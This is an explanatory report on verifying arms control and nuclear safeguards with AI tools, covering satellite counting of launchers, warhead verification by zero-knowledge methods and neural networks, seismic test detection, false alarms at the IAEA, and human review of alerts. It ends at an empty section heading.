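Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States responded with countermeasures, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting the limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

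On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement included no steps towards limits. No negotiations were under way by early December.

A treaty between the United States, Russia and China would be hard to design even with political will. Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, quotes China's position that such a deal is "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, said that an agreement including China should also include Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated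 New START for the United States, suggested starting with a broad framework that sets no ceilings or timetables. These forces currently have no agreed limits to verify, so the methods below are preparation for a treaty that may not come.

### Counting launchers from space

Large missile silos are difficult to hide during construction. Builders have to dig a deep, wide hole with special equipment, usually far from cities, and the excavated earth forms a visible heap. Silos also look much alike across countries. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers found 320 new silos in China in 2021. Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers come from a small number of known assembly buildings, which satellites can watch.

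Seeing a launcher does not establish whether it holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that the United States and Russia help each other check both by satellite. Cold War treaties relied on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence, and on a promise not to interfere with them. Morić and Korda call their version "cooperative technical means" because each side would actively display its weapons to the other's satellites. New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications would continue, but without on-site inspections.

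| What needs checking | Under New START | Under the satellite proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo or submarine tube holds a missile | Inspectors visit selected launchers | The host opens the door in a time window that the other side chooses |
| Number and location of bombers | Inspectors read identifier tags | Software counts aircraft in radar images, and sharper optical images show codes painted on them |
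| Mobile launchers at their bases | Inspectors read identifier tags | The host marks the launchers and exposes them to satellites |
| Warheads on a missile | Inspectors count covered objects on one missile they select | The host uncovers the front section as a satellite passes |
| Warheads in storage | No check inside the storage sites | Radar images reveal traffic around the sites |

The main task for AI is monitoring air bases. Radar satellites would image a base in any weather, and an algorithm would find the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the base to read the codes on the aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, taken in 2020.

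The demonstration covered one base, but a treaty would need an error rate measured across many bases, seasons and types of aircraft. If a country declares 12 bombers at a base and the software finds each one 95% of the time, it will find all 12 in only 54% of images (0.95¹²), so nearly half the images would appear to contradict an honest declaration. Several images taken on different days would correct most of these errors, unless the same aircraft was hard to recognise every time. Errors are also easier to resolve than in a search for secret sites, because analysts have a declared number to check.

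Image sharpness limits the other checks. In a 30-centimetre-resolution commercial image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five round shapes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can take sharper images, such as a secret American one that Trump posted online in 2019, which had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. A company now has a licence to sell images of about that quality. The host could also help by lighting the inside of the silo or painting the missile's cover in a distinctive colour.

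Loading a missile into a silo is easier to notice than the missile itself, because it takes a crane, a special vehicle and a security detail. A Sandia report from 2000 put the loading time for one large Russian missile at about 12 hours, so the two sides would need images more than once every 12 hours. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone provide enough images.

Warheads travel inside re-entry vehicles, cones that protect them as they fall through the atmosphere. Under New START, an inspector counted the bumps these cones made under a cover and compared the count with the number declared for that missile. A satellite could count uncovered cones without anyone having to travel, so the parties could agree to more checks each year. For example, if one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of including at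 least one such missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 30 checks would have a 96% chance.

Storage sites come last in the plan because they are the hardest to verify. New START did not let inspectors into them, and it did not cover shorter-range weapons, of which the United States has about 200 and Russia between 1,000 and 2,000. Radar satellites could help monitor these sites because they record the phase of the returning wave as well as its strength. Undisturbed ground returns almost the same pattern of phases on every pass, but tyre tracks change it. Software could compare successive images of the roads around a storage site and alert analysts to unusual traffic, even if no satellite was overhead when the lorries passed. Morić and Korda suggest making the traces clearer by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them that a lorry would move but the wind would not.

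### Objections to doing without inspectors

Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first be less likely to detect a violation than one with on-site inspections. Satellite images cannot show whether a cone holds a nuclear warhead or is empty, so counting cones from space gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Satellites also observe too little to track every movement of a few warheads. The scheme is meant to detect a build-up large enough to matter militarily and to make smaller violations increasingly expensive to hide.

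The best evidence that arms-control limits can be verified without inspectors is a US State Department assessment from January 2025. There had been no inspections for years, and Russia had stopped sharing data almost two years earlier, yet the department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the New START limits. This shows that intelligence without inspectors can rule out a large breach for some time. It is weaker support for relying on intelligence permanently, because analysts were still using what they had learned about Russian bases from a decade of inspections and data exchanges, and that knowledge goes out of date. It also provides little evidence about smaller breaches.

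Morić and Korda propose a successor to New START that keeps the numerical limits but gives up inspections. Critics disagree about what such a treaty would lack. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argued that New START's verification was already much weaker than it looked, even with inspectors, and that Russia's record of violations called for a high standard. Someone who holds that view is unlikely to accept a successor with fewer checks. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, wants nearly the reverse of Morić and Korda's proposal, a new treaty that concentrates on inspections and information sharing and drops the emphasis on numerical limits.

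The dispute is partly about what inspections are for. Morić and Korda point out that inspectors rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better warning sign. If so, a country that declines to open a silo door for a satellite gives the same warning as one that turns away an inspector. But inspectors also learn in detail how the other side works, which is much of what Albertson wants to preserve. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) took a middle position, in which remote monitoring complements inspections and may make them less intrusive and cheaper.

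The satellite plan is politically easier in the short term, because Russia objects to inspectors but might not object to satellites, which pass overhead anyway. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar when they observed the SALT II treaty of 1979 until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it, and checked on each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Morić and Korda also suggest an informal agreement that China and others could join. Software could count Chinese launchers just as it counts Russian ones, but the method is most useful when the count can be compared with a country's own figures, and China publishes none.

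A scheme based on images also needs a reliable supply of them. Governments have their own satellites, but Morić and Korda want to use commercial images as well, so that a country could publicly show evidence of a violation without revealing its secret capabilities. The restrictions on images of Iran in 2026 showed how quickly that supply can shrink in a crisis.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

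Counting launchers was enough for past treaties because a warhead without a missile or bomber is of little immediate use. If a future treaty limits stored warheads or requires a country to dismantle them, inspectors will have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. New START inspectors used radiation detectors for the opposite purpose, to check that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

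Specialists have two main approaches to verifying warheads. In the attribute approach, inspectors measure certain properties of the object and check them against agreed criteria. This works for any type of warhead, but the two sides have to agree on criteria that are strict enough to be convincing yet vague enough not to reveal sensitive information. In the template approach, inspectors compare a set of the object's features with those of a reference warhead. This needs no published criteria, but it only works for warheads of the same design, and the inspectors need some reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

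Both approaches involve measuring secret information. The traditional remedy is an information barrier, an automated system that takes the measurement inside a closed box and displays only "yes" or "no". American, British and Russian laboratories have worked on such systems. The inspector has to trust that the box does not display "yes" regardless of what it measures, and the host has to trust that it does not store or transmit anything. Each side wants to examine the electronics thoroughly but distrusts any component the other has handled, and the two sides have never agreed on how to build one of these systems.

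A different idea, the zero-knowledge proof, comes from cryptography. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration is a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door at the far end. One person claims to know the door's password. She walks in by the left or right branch while the other person looks away, and he then calls out which branch she must return by. She can always obey if she knows the password, but otherwise she succeeds only when she happened to enter by the branch he calls, which is half the time. After 16 rounds, the chance that she has succeeded every time by luck is 1 in 65,536, and he still hasn't learned the password.

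In 2014, Alexander Glaser of Princeton and two colleagues applied the idea to warheads. They proposed shining neutrons through the object onto an array of bubble detectors, small tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The tubes contain no electronics that could be hacked. Before the test, the host secretly puts bubbles into each tube to make a negative of the template's image.

An example with invented numbers shows how this hides the design. Suppose the agreed total for every tube is 1,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead adds about 300 to one tube and 450 to another. The host prepares the first tube with about 700 bubbles and the second with about 550. After the test, every tube contains about 1,000 bubbles whatever the design, so the inspector sees a flat image with random variation of about 32 bubbles per tube. A different object would push some totals well away from 1,000.

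The host could cheat by preparing the tubes so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets, and the inspector picks at random which set to use on the template and which on the object under test. A set prepared for a fake gives the wrong result on the template, so a cheating host risks being caught in every round.

R. Scott Kemp and colleagues later developed a related method that uses physical processes instead of electronics to encrypt the measurement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. The main weakness of methods that depend on a template is that the inspector has to accept one object as genuine before testing the rest.

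### A neural network in place of the template

Four researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed replacing the template with a trained model. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The host declares its nuclear material, and the two sides together simulate a large number of measurements on genuine and non-genuine objects.
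2. They train a neural network to tell the two groups apart, and seal it.
3. They prepare numbered sets of equipment, and the inspector chooses one at random to confirm that the parts match their numbers.
4. The host builds a wall with a random pattern of holes between the object and the bubble detectors, without showing the inspector the pattern. The wall scrambles the neutrons on their way to the detectors.
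5. The inspector starts the measurement, enters the bubble counts into the network and gets a yes or no.

The inspector never sees a reference warhead, and the same network could in principle check several designs, which would remove the two main problems with the template approach.

All the data came from simulations. Lyu and colleagues call the network's accuracy good but give no error rate, and they withheld some of the designs in their tests because the data are classified. Simulation was also a weakness in the Los Alamos work on gamma spectra, where the learned models lost their advantage on real measurements. A warhead test would have to work on real objects, which few people outside weapons laboratories can measure.

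Repetition also protects less here than in the tunnel, where each round is a fresh guess and the chance of a successful bluff halves every time. If a network misclassifies an object, it may well make the same mistake with a different pattern of holes, and 16 rounds would then add little. The 1 in 65,536 figure is the chance of passing every round by luck and doesn't account for flaws in the network. A "yes" means that the counts resemble those of the simulated objects that the two sides agreed to label as genuine.

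The secrecy claim also needs more support. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, images made with the wall in place no longer show the object's outline. This illustrates the method but does not prove that nobody could extract design information by combining many scrambled measurements. The network itself may be sensitive, since its parameters depend on the examples used to train it. Two governments would also have to agree on who runs the simulations and who checks the finished model.

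Press coverage was more enthusiastic, though The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) noted that only the first step of the scheme had been completed. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* lists the steps as training the AI on sensitive data, getting military approval without risking leaks, and persuading sceptical countries such as the United States to accept the method. The second and third steps look harder than the first.

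### Detecting nuclear tests

American officials have accused China of resuming nuclear testing, and the two countries discussed the accusation on the sidelines of international meetings in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Disputes like this are why an independent record of underground events is needed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation set up in Vienna to prepare for the treaty already runs a worldwide monitoring network, which is planned to have 337 facilities. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and some collect radioactive particles and gases.

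A seismic station records when a wave arrived, how strong it was and roughly which direction it came from. One station's records are not enough to identify the cause or exact location of a vibration. Earthquakes, mining blasts and local noise all produce such records, and signals from different events overlap. The first step is association, which means working out which signals at different stations came from the same event.

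Suppose an underground event happens at 12:00:00, and its waves take 300 seconds to reach station A, 500 seconds to reach B and 600 to reach C. The stations should record them at 12:05:00, 12:08:20 and 12:10:00. Signals within a second or two of those times are consistent with a single event. Another signal at station A at 12:06:30 doesn't match, so it must be noise or belong to a different event. With many stations and thousands of signals, there are far too many possible groupings for a program to try them all. The traditional solution is to lay a grid of points over the globe, collect the signals consistent with an event at each point, and keep the groups that include signals from enough stations.

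NET-VISA, a program developed for the test-ban organisation, treats association as a problem in probability. Bayes' rule gives the basic calculation:

probability of an explanation, given the signals ∝ probability of the explanation beforehand × probability of the signals if it is true

An explanation is a complete list of events, with the signals that each one produced and the signals left over as noise. A Bayesian program scores an explanation based on how often events occur in each region, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, how far arrival times usually stray from the predictions, and how often each station records noise. Developers can use machine learning to estimate all of these from past records.

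Stations that record nothing also count as evidence. Take an invented event that five stations should each have a 90% chance of detecting, while noise has a 1% chance of producing a signal at the right moment at any one of them. Before any signals arrive, the odds of such an event are 1 to 100,000. If four stations record a signal and one does not, the signals are about 6.6 million times more probable with an event than without one:

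(0.9⁴ × 0.1) ÷ (0.01⁴ × 0.99) ≈ 6,600,000

Multiplying this ratio by the initial odds makes a real event about 66 times more likely than a coincidence. If only two of the five stations record a signal, the ratio falls to about 8, and after the same multiplication a coincidence is far more likely. A rule that accepted any two matching signals would still have reported an event in that case, while requiring all five would have missed the real one.

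The program cannot score every possible explanation, so it starts with one and tries changes to it, such as adding, removing or moving an event, or assigning a signal to a different event. It keeps changes that make the whole explanation more probable. This lets it separate overlapping events that a method working through one grid point at a time may confuse.

Developers of nuclear-test monitoring programs need to set the initial odds with particular care. Past records are mostly of earthquakes, which cluster along the edges of tectonic plates. A program that relied too heavily on these records would need much stronger evidence to detect an event in a quiet region, where a nuclear test might take place. They therefore have to assign a reasonable probability to an event anywhere on Earth, even though this causes more false detections in quiet regions.

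Missed and false events have to be measured together, since a program can always reduce one by allowing more of the other. Programs are usually compared against a list of events that human analysts have reviewed, but that list is also imperfect. If a program reports a small event that the analysts overlooked, it is counted as false, and only a second look at the original recordings can establish whether the event was real.

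Association gives an event's time, place and size. Specialists then use its depth and the types of wave it produced to decide whether it was an explosion, but a chemical explosion can resemble a small nuclear one. Radioactive gas or particles that match the time and place are the most direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear, though an underground test may release very little. The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle such cases, but only once it enters into force.

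## False alarms and wrongful suspicion

Undeclared activity is so rare that most alerts about it will be false. The harm a false alert does depends on who examines it and what they do next.

### From an alert to a finding of non-compliance

Several people stand between an alert and an accusation. The table sets out the usual steps at the IAEA.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A model gives an image, document or reading a score above the threshold | Software, at a threshold that staff chose |
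| Analyst's check | Someone looks at the evidence and tries to find an ordinary explanation | An analyst or inspector |
| Question to the state | The agency asks for an explanation and may ask for access | Safeguards staff |
| Anomaly | The answer does not settle the matter, so the agency treats it as a possible sign of diversion or undeclared activity | Safeguards staff and their managers |
| Safeguards conclusion | The agency judges the state on all the evidence | The IAEA secretariat |
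| Report to the Board of Governors | Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes it on | Inspectors and the director general |
| Finding of non-compliance | Member states decide whether non-compliance has occurred | The 35-member Board |

The order can vary. For example, a serious anomaly may reach the Board before the IAEA draws its annual safeguards conclusions. Software makes a decision only in the first row, and the IAEA's 2025 workshop concluded that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions.

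Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may seek complementary access to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's declaration. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. A high score from a model would be a poor reason, so someone has to put the concern into words. The state can ask for managed access, which protects commercial or sensitive information but must still let inspectors resolve the question. The agency can also call for a special inspection if it finds the available information, including the state's explanations, inadequate, but it must consult the state first.

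The last two steps follow Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the process is automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each stage.

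In practice, the Board has considerable room for judgement. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, finds it surprising that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no accepted definitions. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Iran called the resolution political (The Express Tribune, 2026). A finding therefore depends on diplomacy as well as evidence, and a mistaken suspicion could influence votes even if no inspector had confirmed it.

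### The base rate of undeclared activity

Suppose software screens 10,000 places, such as buildings, companies or institutes, and 2 of them have undeclared activity. The software has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be good for such a varied collection.

Real alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

False alerts: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of alerts that are real: 1.9 ÷ 101.9 ≈ 2%

The software produces about 102 alerts, about 100 of them for innocent sites. An official who hears that the system "finds 95% of undeclared sites" could easily conclude that a flagged site is 95% likely to be undeclared, when the probability is about 2%.

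As with the seismic signals, each piece of evidence multiplies the initial odds. An alert multiplies them by the recall divided by the false alarm rate (0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95), which raises them from about 1:5,000 to about 1:53.

A second, independent check with the same error rates multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 95 again, to about 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. About 1.8 of the 1.9 real alerts pass the second check, but only 1 of the 100 false ones does, so the analyst has a list of about three places instead of 102. Recall falls to 0.95², or about 90%, because a real site has to pass both checks.

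### Why a second check is often not independent

The 64% figure assumes that an innocent site that sets off the first check is no more likely than other innocent sites to set off the second. This assumption fails if both checks use the same data. Two models given the same satellite image may both misclassify a factory as an enrichment plant because they use the same view of its roof and fences.

Suppose the second check still has a false alarm rate of 1% overall, but wrongly confirms 10% of the first check's false alerts. About 10 false alerts then remain alongside 1.8 real ones, so 15% of the remaining alerts are real instead of 64%. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the first check's false alerts, the share is about 3.5%, hardly better than with a single check.

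Using different kinds of data reduces the risk of false alarms but doesn't remove it, because the evidence may not be independent. A rumour may prompt an analyst to examine a satellite image and also influence how a trade record is interpreted. Two models adapted from the same foundation model may share its mistakes. A person who sees the software's alert before looking at the evidence isn't fully independent either.

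### Missed diversions and the choice of threshold

A missed diversion can be more serious than a false alarm. In November 1990, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone had expected, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a US presidential panel.

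*Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021), from an IAEA technical meeting on AI, noted a "need to penalize false-negatives" (misses) in models for camera surveillance. Developers can do this by making a miss count for, say, 20 times as much as a false alarm during training, and the model then gives higher scores to doubtful cases.

Staff can get a similar effect after training by lowering the alert threshold. If a model's scores are reliable probabilities, a simple rule gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost:

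threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should raise an alert for anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. The table compares three hypothetical thresholds on the same 10,000 places.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Alerts | Share real | Real sites missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
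| High | 60% | 0.1% | 11 | 11% | 0.8 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 102 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 502 | 0.4% | 0.02 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about 130 alerts for each additional site found, and lowering it from medium to low adds about 5,000. Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends on what each one leads to. If an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss an alert, the 400 extra alerts at the low threshold take about 67 hours, which an inspectorate might accept, but it could not put 400 extra questions to governments.

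It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for software alerts and demand much stronger evidence before anyone contacts a state. An inspectorate also has to consider how often it repeats a test, because even a small false alarm rate adds up over a year of monthly material balances.

### Al-Hasakah, Syria

Analysts without machine learning have made the same kinds of mistake, and their cases are the best evidence of the harm a wrong alert can do. In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in Al-Hasakah. IAEA investigators were studying satellite images of the Middle East because they believed that A. Q. Khan's network had another customer. They found that the city's largest industrial complex closely matched the plans for Libya's centrifuge plant, with a large building and three smaller ones in the same arrangement. Even the covered parking was similar,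 according to *U.N. probes possible Syria-Pakistan nuclear ties*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News in November 2011.

The IAEA asked to visit the complex, but Syria did not respond. Suspicion of Syria in general was reasonable, because earlier in 2011 the agency had concluded that a different site, which Israel bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board had found Syria in non-compliance over it. But Hibbs (2011), in *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria*, pointed out that the agency had never named Al-Hasakah in its reports to the Board. The formal process had kept an unconfirmed suspicion out of the official record, and the public learned of it from a diplomat and a former investigator who spoke anonymously.

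Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) describes how Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, settled the matter by telephone. He noticed manufacturers' logos on machines in photographs on the factory's website and called the companies. He reached Jürgen Grobe, an East German engineer who had supervised the construction of a cotton-spinning factory there from 1981 to 1984. Grobe described the layout before he saw the satellite image. The three smaller buildings were warehouses for cotton, polyester and the finished product. A satellite image from May 1984 showed the factory already standing, four months after Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer.

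The factory did resemble the Libyan plans, but the resemblance was misleading. The investigators had searched a whole region for a building that matched one drawing, and a large hall with a few warehouses is not an unusual design, so a coincidental match was possible. Jeffrey Lewis, the blog's publisher, argued that the rumour had been influencing policy before it became public. Even if Syria had admitted everything about its reactor, some officials would still have taken the factory as a sign of a hidden second programme.

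### Kumchang-ri, North Korea

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*, a South Korean politician claimed that the site would hold reactors and a reprocessing plant, and cited power lines and a dam as proof. A large secret excavation could have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had promised to freeze its reactor programme.

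NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea first asked for $300 million for access to the site, later accepted food aid instead, and received food worth about that much after the inspection. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the United States described its food aid as strictly humanitarian.

Fourteen American specialists visited the North Korean tunnels in May 1999 and spent two days measuring and filming them, choosing their own routes and pace. The US government reported mostly bare rock and no sign that North Korea had ever installed equipment, in a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). It concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing. A second team found the complex empty and unfinished a year later, according to the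 US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The visits ruled out a nuclear plant at that time but not a later conversion. The US government acknowledged, as critics did, that the tunnels could hold such a plant after substantial changes. The empty tunnels also did not clear North Korea in general, since it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Suspicion of a state can be justified even when suspicion of a particular site is wrong. A false alarm about a site is then harder to correct, because people who rightly distrust the state have little reason to welcome the correction.

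### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes in the years before the 2003 war. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges and treated them as compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets.

The commission found that analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges. The tubes could, but they had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts also described Iraq's explanation as a "cover story", so they counted even contradictory facts as support for their theory. The commission traced this partly to 1991, when the agencies were embarrassed by what they had missed. Past deception was a good reason to doubt Iraq, but analysts had come to require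 proof that it did not have weapons.

The IAEA tested Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, described the work to the Security Council on 7 March 2003 in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq had raised suspicion by repeatedly tightening or changing the tubes' tolerances, the permitted variation in their dimensions. Design documents, purchase records, minutes of meetings and interviews showed that engineers copying an imported rocket had changed the specifications each time the project ran into trouble. The agency concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges. Inspectors had also found no sign of nuclear activity in buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or rebuilt since 1998.

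The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. American investigators in the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rocket production was the best explanation for the tubes. The tubes were only part of the case for war, and nobody can know whether identifying them correctly would have prevented it. But inspectors had publicly contradicted the mistake before the invasion, which suggests that correcting a false alarm does little good if decision-makers have already made up their minds.

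### Whether reviewers trust alerts too much

Human review removes false alarms only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested this at Sandia National Laboratories with simulated software whose accuracy they could set.

Most participants were online workers, who searched images for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes. Without help they were right 79% of the time. They did better when software marked supposed targets, even when the software was right only half the time, and better still as it became more accurate.

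However, the more accurate the software was, the fewer of its mistakes participants noticed. They also answered faster, which suggests they were searching less carefully. Misses were harder to notice than false alarms, and participants often failed to find more than half of the targets the software had left unmarked.

A second test used photographs of cooling towers and other tall structures, with software that was right 80% of the time. Wrong suggestions made novices less accurate than they were with no help. A small group of nuclear fuel specialists did no worse with wrong suggestions than with none. This is encouraging for inspectorates, but cooling towers are easy for specialists to recognise, and the team expected that experts looking at unfamiliar equipment might behave more like novices.

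Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting thresholds to reduce misses, even if this causes more false alarms, much as the 2021 meeting did. They also warn that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. The experiments involved single images and simple decisions, not weeks of footage or a file on a whole country, so the size of the effect in an inspectorate is unknown. An analyst may become careless with alerts after dismissing many false ones, or may accept a mistake from software that has been right all year. An inspectorate could measure both tendencies by mixing known test cases into the normal workload.

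### Remedies

One proposed remedy is to calibrate the model's confidence, so that, for example, about 80% of the alerts it rates as 80% likely are real. A model calibrated on a balanced test set would be far too confident in a real search, for the same reason as with trade records. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but nobody knows how many undeclared sites exist. If the 10,000 places in the earlier example included 20 real sites instead of 2, 16% of alerts would be real. An inspectorate could more honestly give a range of probabilities than a single figure, and state the assumptions behind it.

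An explanation of a model's output, such as one from SHAP, can be correct even when the alert is wrong. At Al-Hasakah, a perfect explanation would have pointed to the large hall and the three smaller buildings beside it, all of which existed. The analyst would still have needed to ask how many ordinary factories look like that.

Independent sources do more to answer that question. The engineer's memory and the 1984 satellite image settled the case because neither came from the newspaper report or the Libyan plans. In the Iraq case, by contrast, the WMD Commission describes a daily stream of reports on the same subject that gave an impression of confirmation even when all of them came from one source. An inspectorate can guard against this by recording each item's origin, so that analysts count separate origins rather than reports.

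Giving the state a chance to answer settled at least the facts in the other two cases. This works best when the state can offer details that inspectors can check, as Iraq did with its engineering records. It fails if the state refuses to answer, as Syria did, though refusal doesn't prove guilt because a government may have other secrets to protect. It also fails if the other side treats every answer as deception. Before asking a question, analysts could write down what answer would change their minds.

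*Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, by Murphy and Barr, describes a September 2022 workshop where 15 participants considered an imaginary system for 2031. The system would combine satellite video, publications, public records and social media to estimate the likelihood of misuse or diversion. The participants listed false accusations of non-compliance among the likely worries of member states. They wanted regular checks for bias, people with the power to intervene, and a documented justification for each decision that leads to a safeguards conclusion. They rated the social media and public records parts as high-impact, partly because the system might confuse people with the same name. All the participants came from the US Department of Energy and its contractors, so the worries they listed reflect an American view of other countries'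 concerns.

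## Trust between states and control of the tools

A state can reject a correct finding. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA reported that it had lost access and continuity of knowledge there. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, did not deny this. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he blamed the United States and Israel for the loss and described Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as "entirely at the disposal of the United States and the West". Better measurements would not have answered his objection, which was to the agency rather than its data. If a finding relied partly on a model built by a rival's laboratory, the accused state could also object to who built the model.

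### What states agreed to

States enter safeguards agreements voluntarily, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025). The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to have one, but nobody can force a state to join the treaty or stay in it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The IAEA's standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, written in the early 1970s, gives states several protections in return for access. The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may share details about a state's safeguards only with its Board of Governors and with staff who need them. A state can refuse an individual inspector, ask the Board to consider any question about how the agency applies the agreement, and take most disputes to arbitration.

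Arbitration does not cover the most serious dispute, a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted material. A state therefore has to contest the evidence before the Board votes, which it can do only if it knows what the evidence is and can check it. The agency is also meant to apply its agreements without discriminating between states. Machine learning complicates both the state's ability to know and check the evidence and the agency's equal treatment of states.

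### The rule that people draw conclusions

The summary of the IAEA's 2025 workshop sets out the basic rule that AI can't replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The agency has to keep human control of its processes and findings. The workshop did not make binding policy, but the agency planned to use its results when writing internal guidelines. Participants accepted that nobody may be able to explain every decision a model makes, and wanted rigorous validation of systems and their outputs. They also warned that rules for AI can quickly become outdated.

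When an interviewer asked Grossi in July 2026 whether he would use AI in office, he similarly said that he would, but that a human should make the final decision (RIA Novosti, *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком*, 2026).

Two initiatives in the IAEA's January 2026 priorities are meant to introduce AI under set rules. Under SGAi, the safeguards department identifies tasks where AI can save time, deploys it for them, and writes policies and procedures for its use. SGLake is a "data lake", a single secure platform for data that the department now keeps in many separate places. The project includes rules that limit access to data by role, and the department plans to add machine-learning tools to the platform.

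The rule about conclusions applies only to the last step of an evaluation. The same list of priorities includes software to support the groups that evaluate states and to help analysts spot significant changes in a state's nuclear industry. Such a change may lead the agency to revise its inspection plan for that state. This software would not recommend conclusions, but it could affect how much inspection a state gets and which evidence its evaluators read first. In the Sandia experiments on computer-assisted search, people overlooked more of a program's mistakes as the program became more accurate. A state therefore has reason to ask about the earlier steps too, even if a person signs the conclusion.

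The *Scientific Programme* for the IAEA's safeguards symposium in Vienna on 9–12 November 2026 included as topics the deployment of AI, the oversight of AI tools over their working life, joint development of safeguards technology, and outsiders' perceptions of safeguards. In his opening speech, Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, urged policymakers, industry, civil society and the agency's own staff to keep the system resilient. He highlighted progress in working more closely with industry on designing plants for inspection, a training programme for national authorities, and better equipment for inspectors. Xinhua's account of the opening does not mention AI.

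### Who supplies the models and the training data

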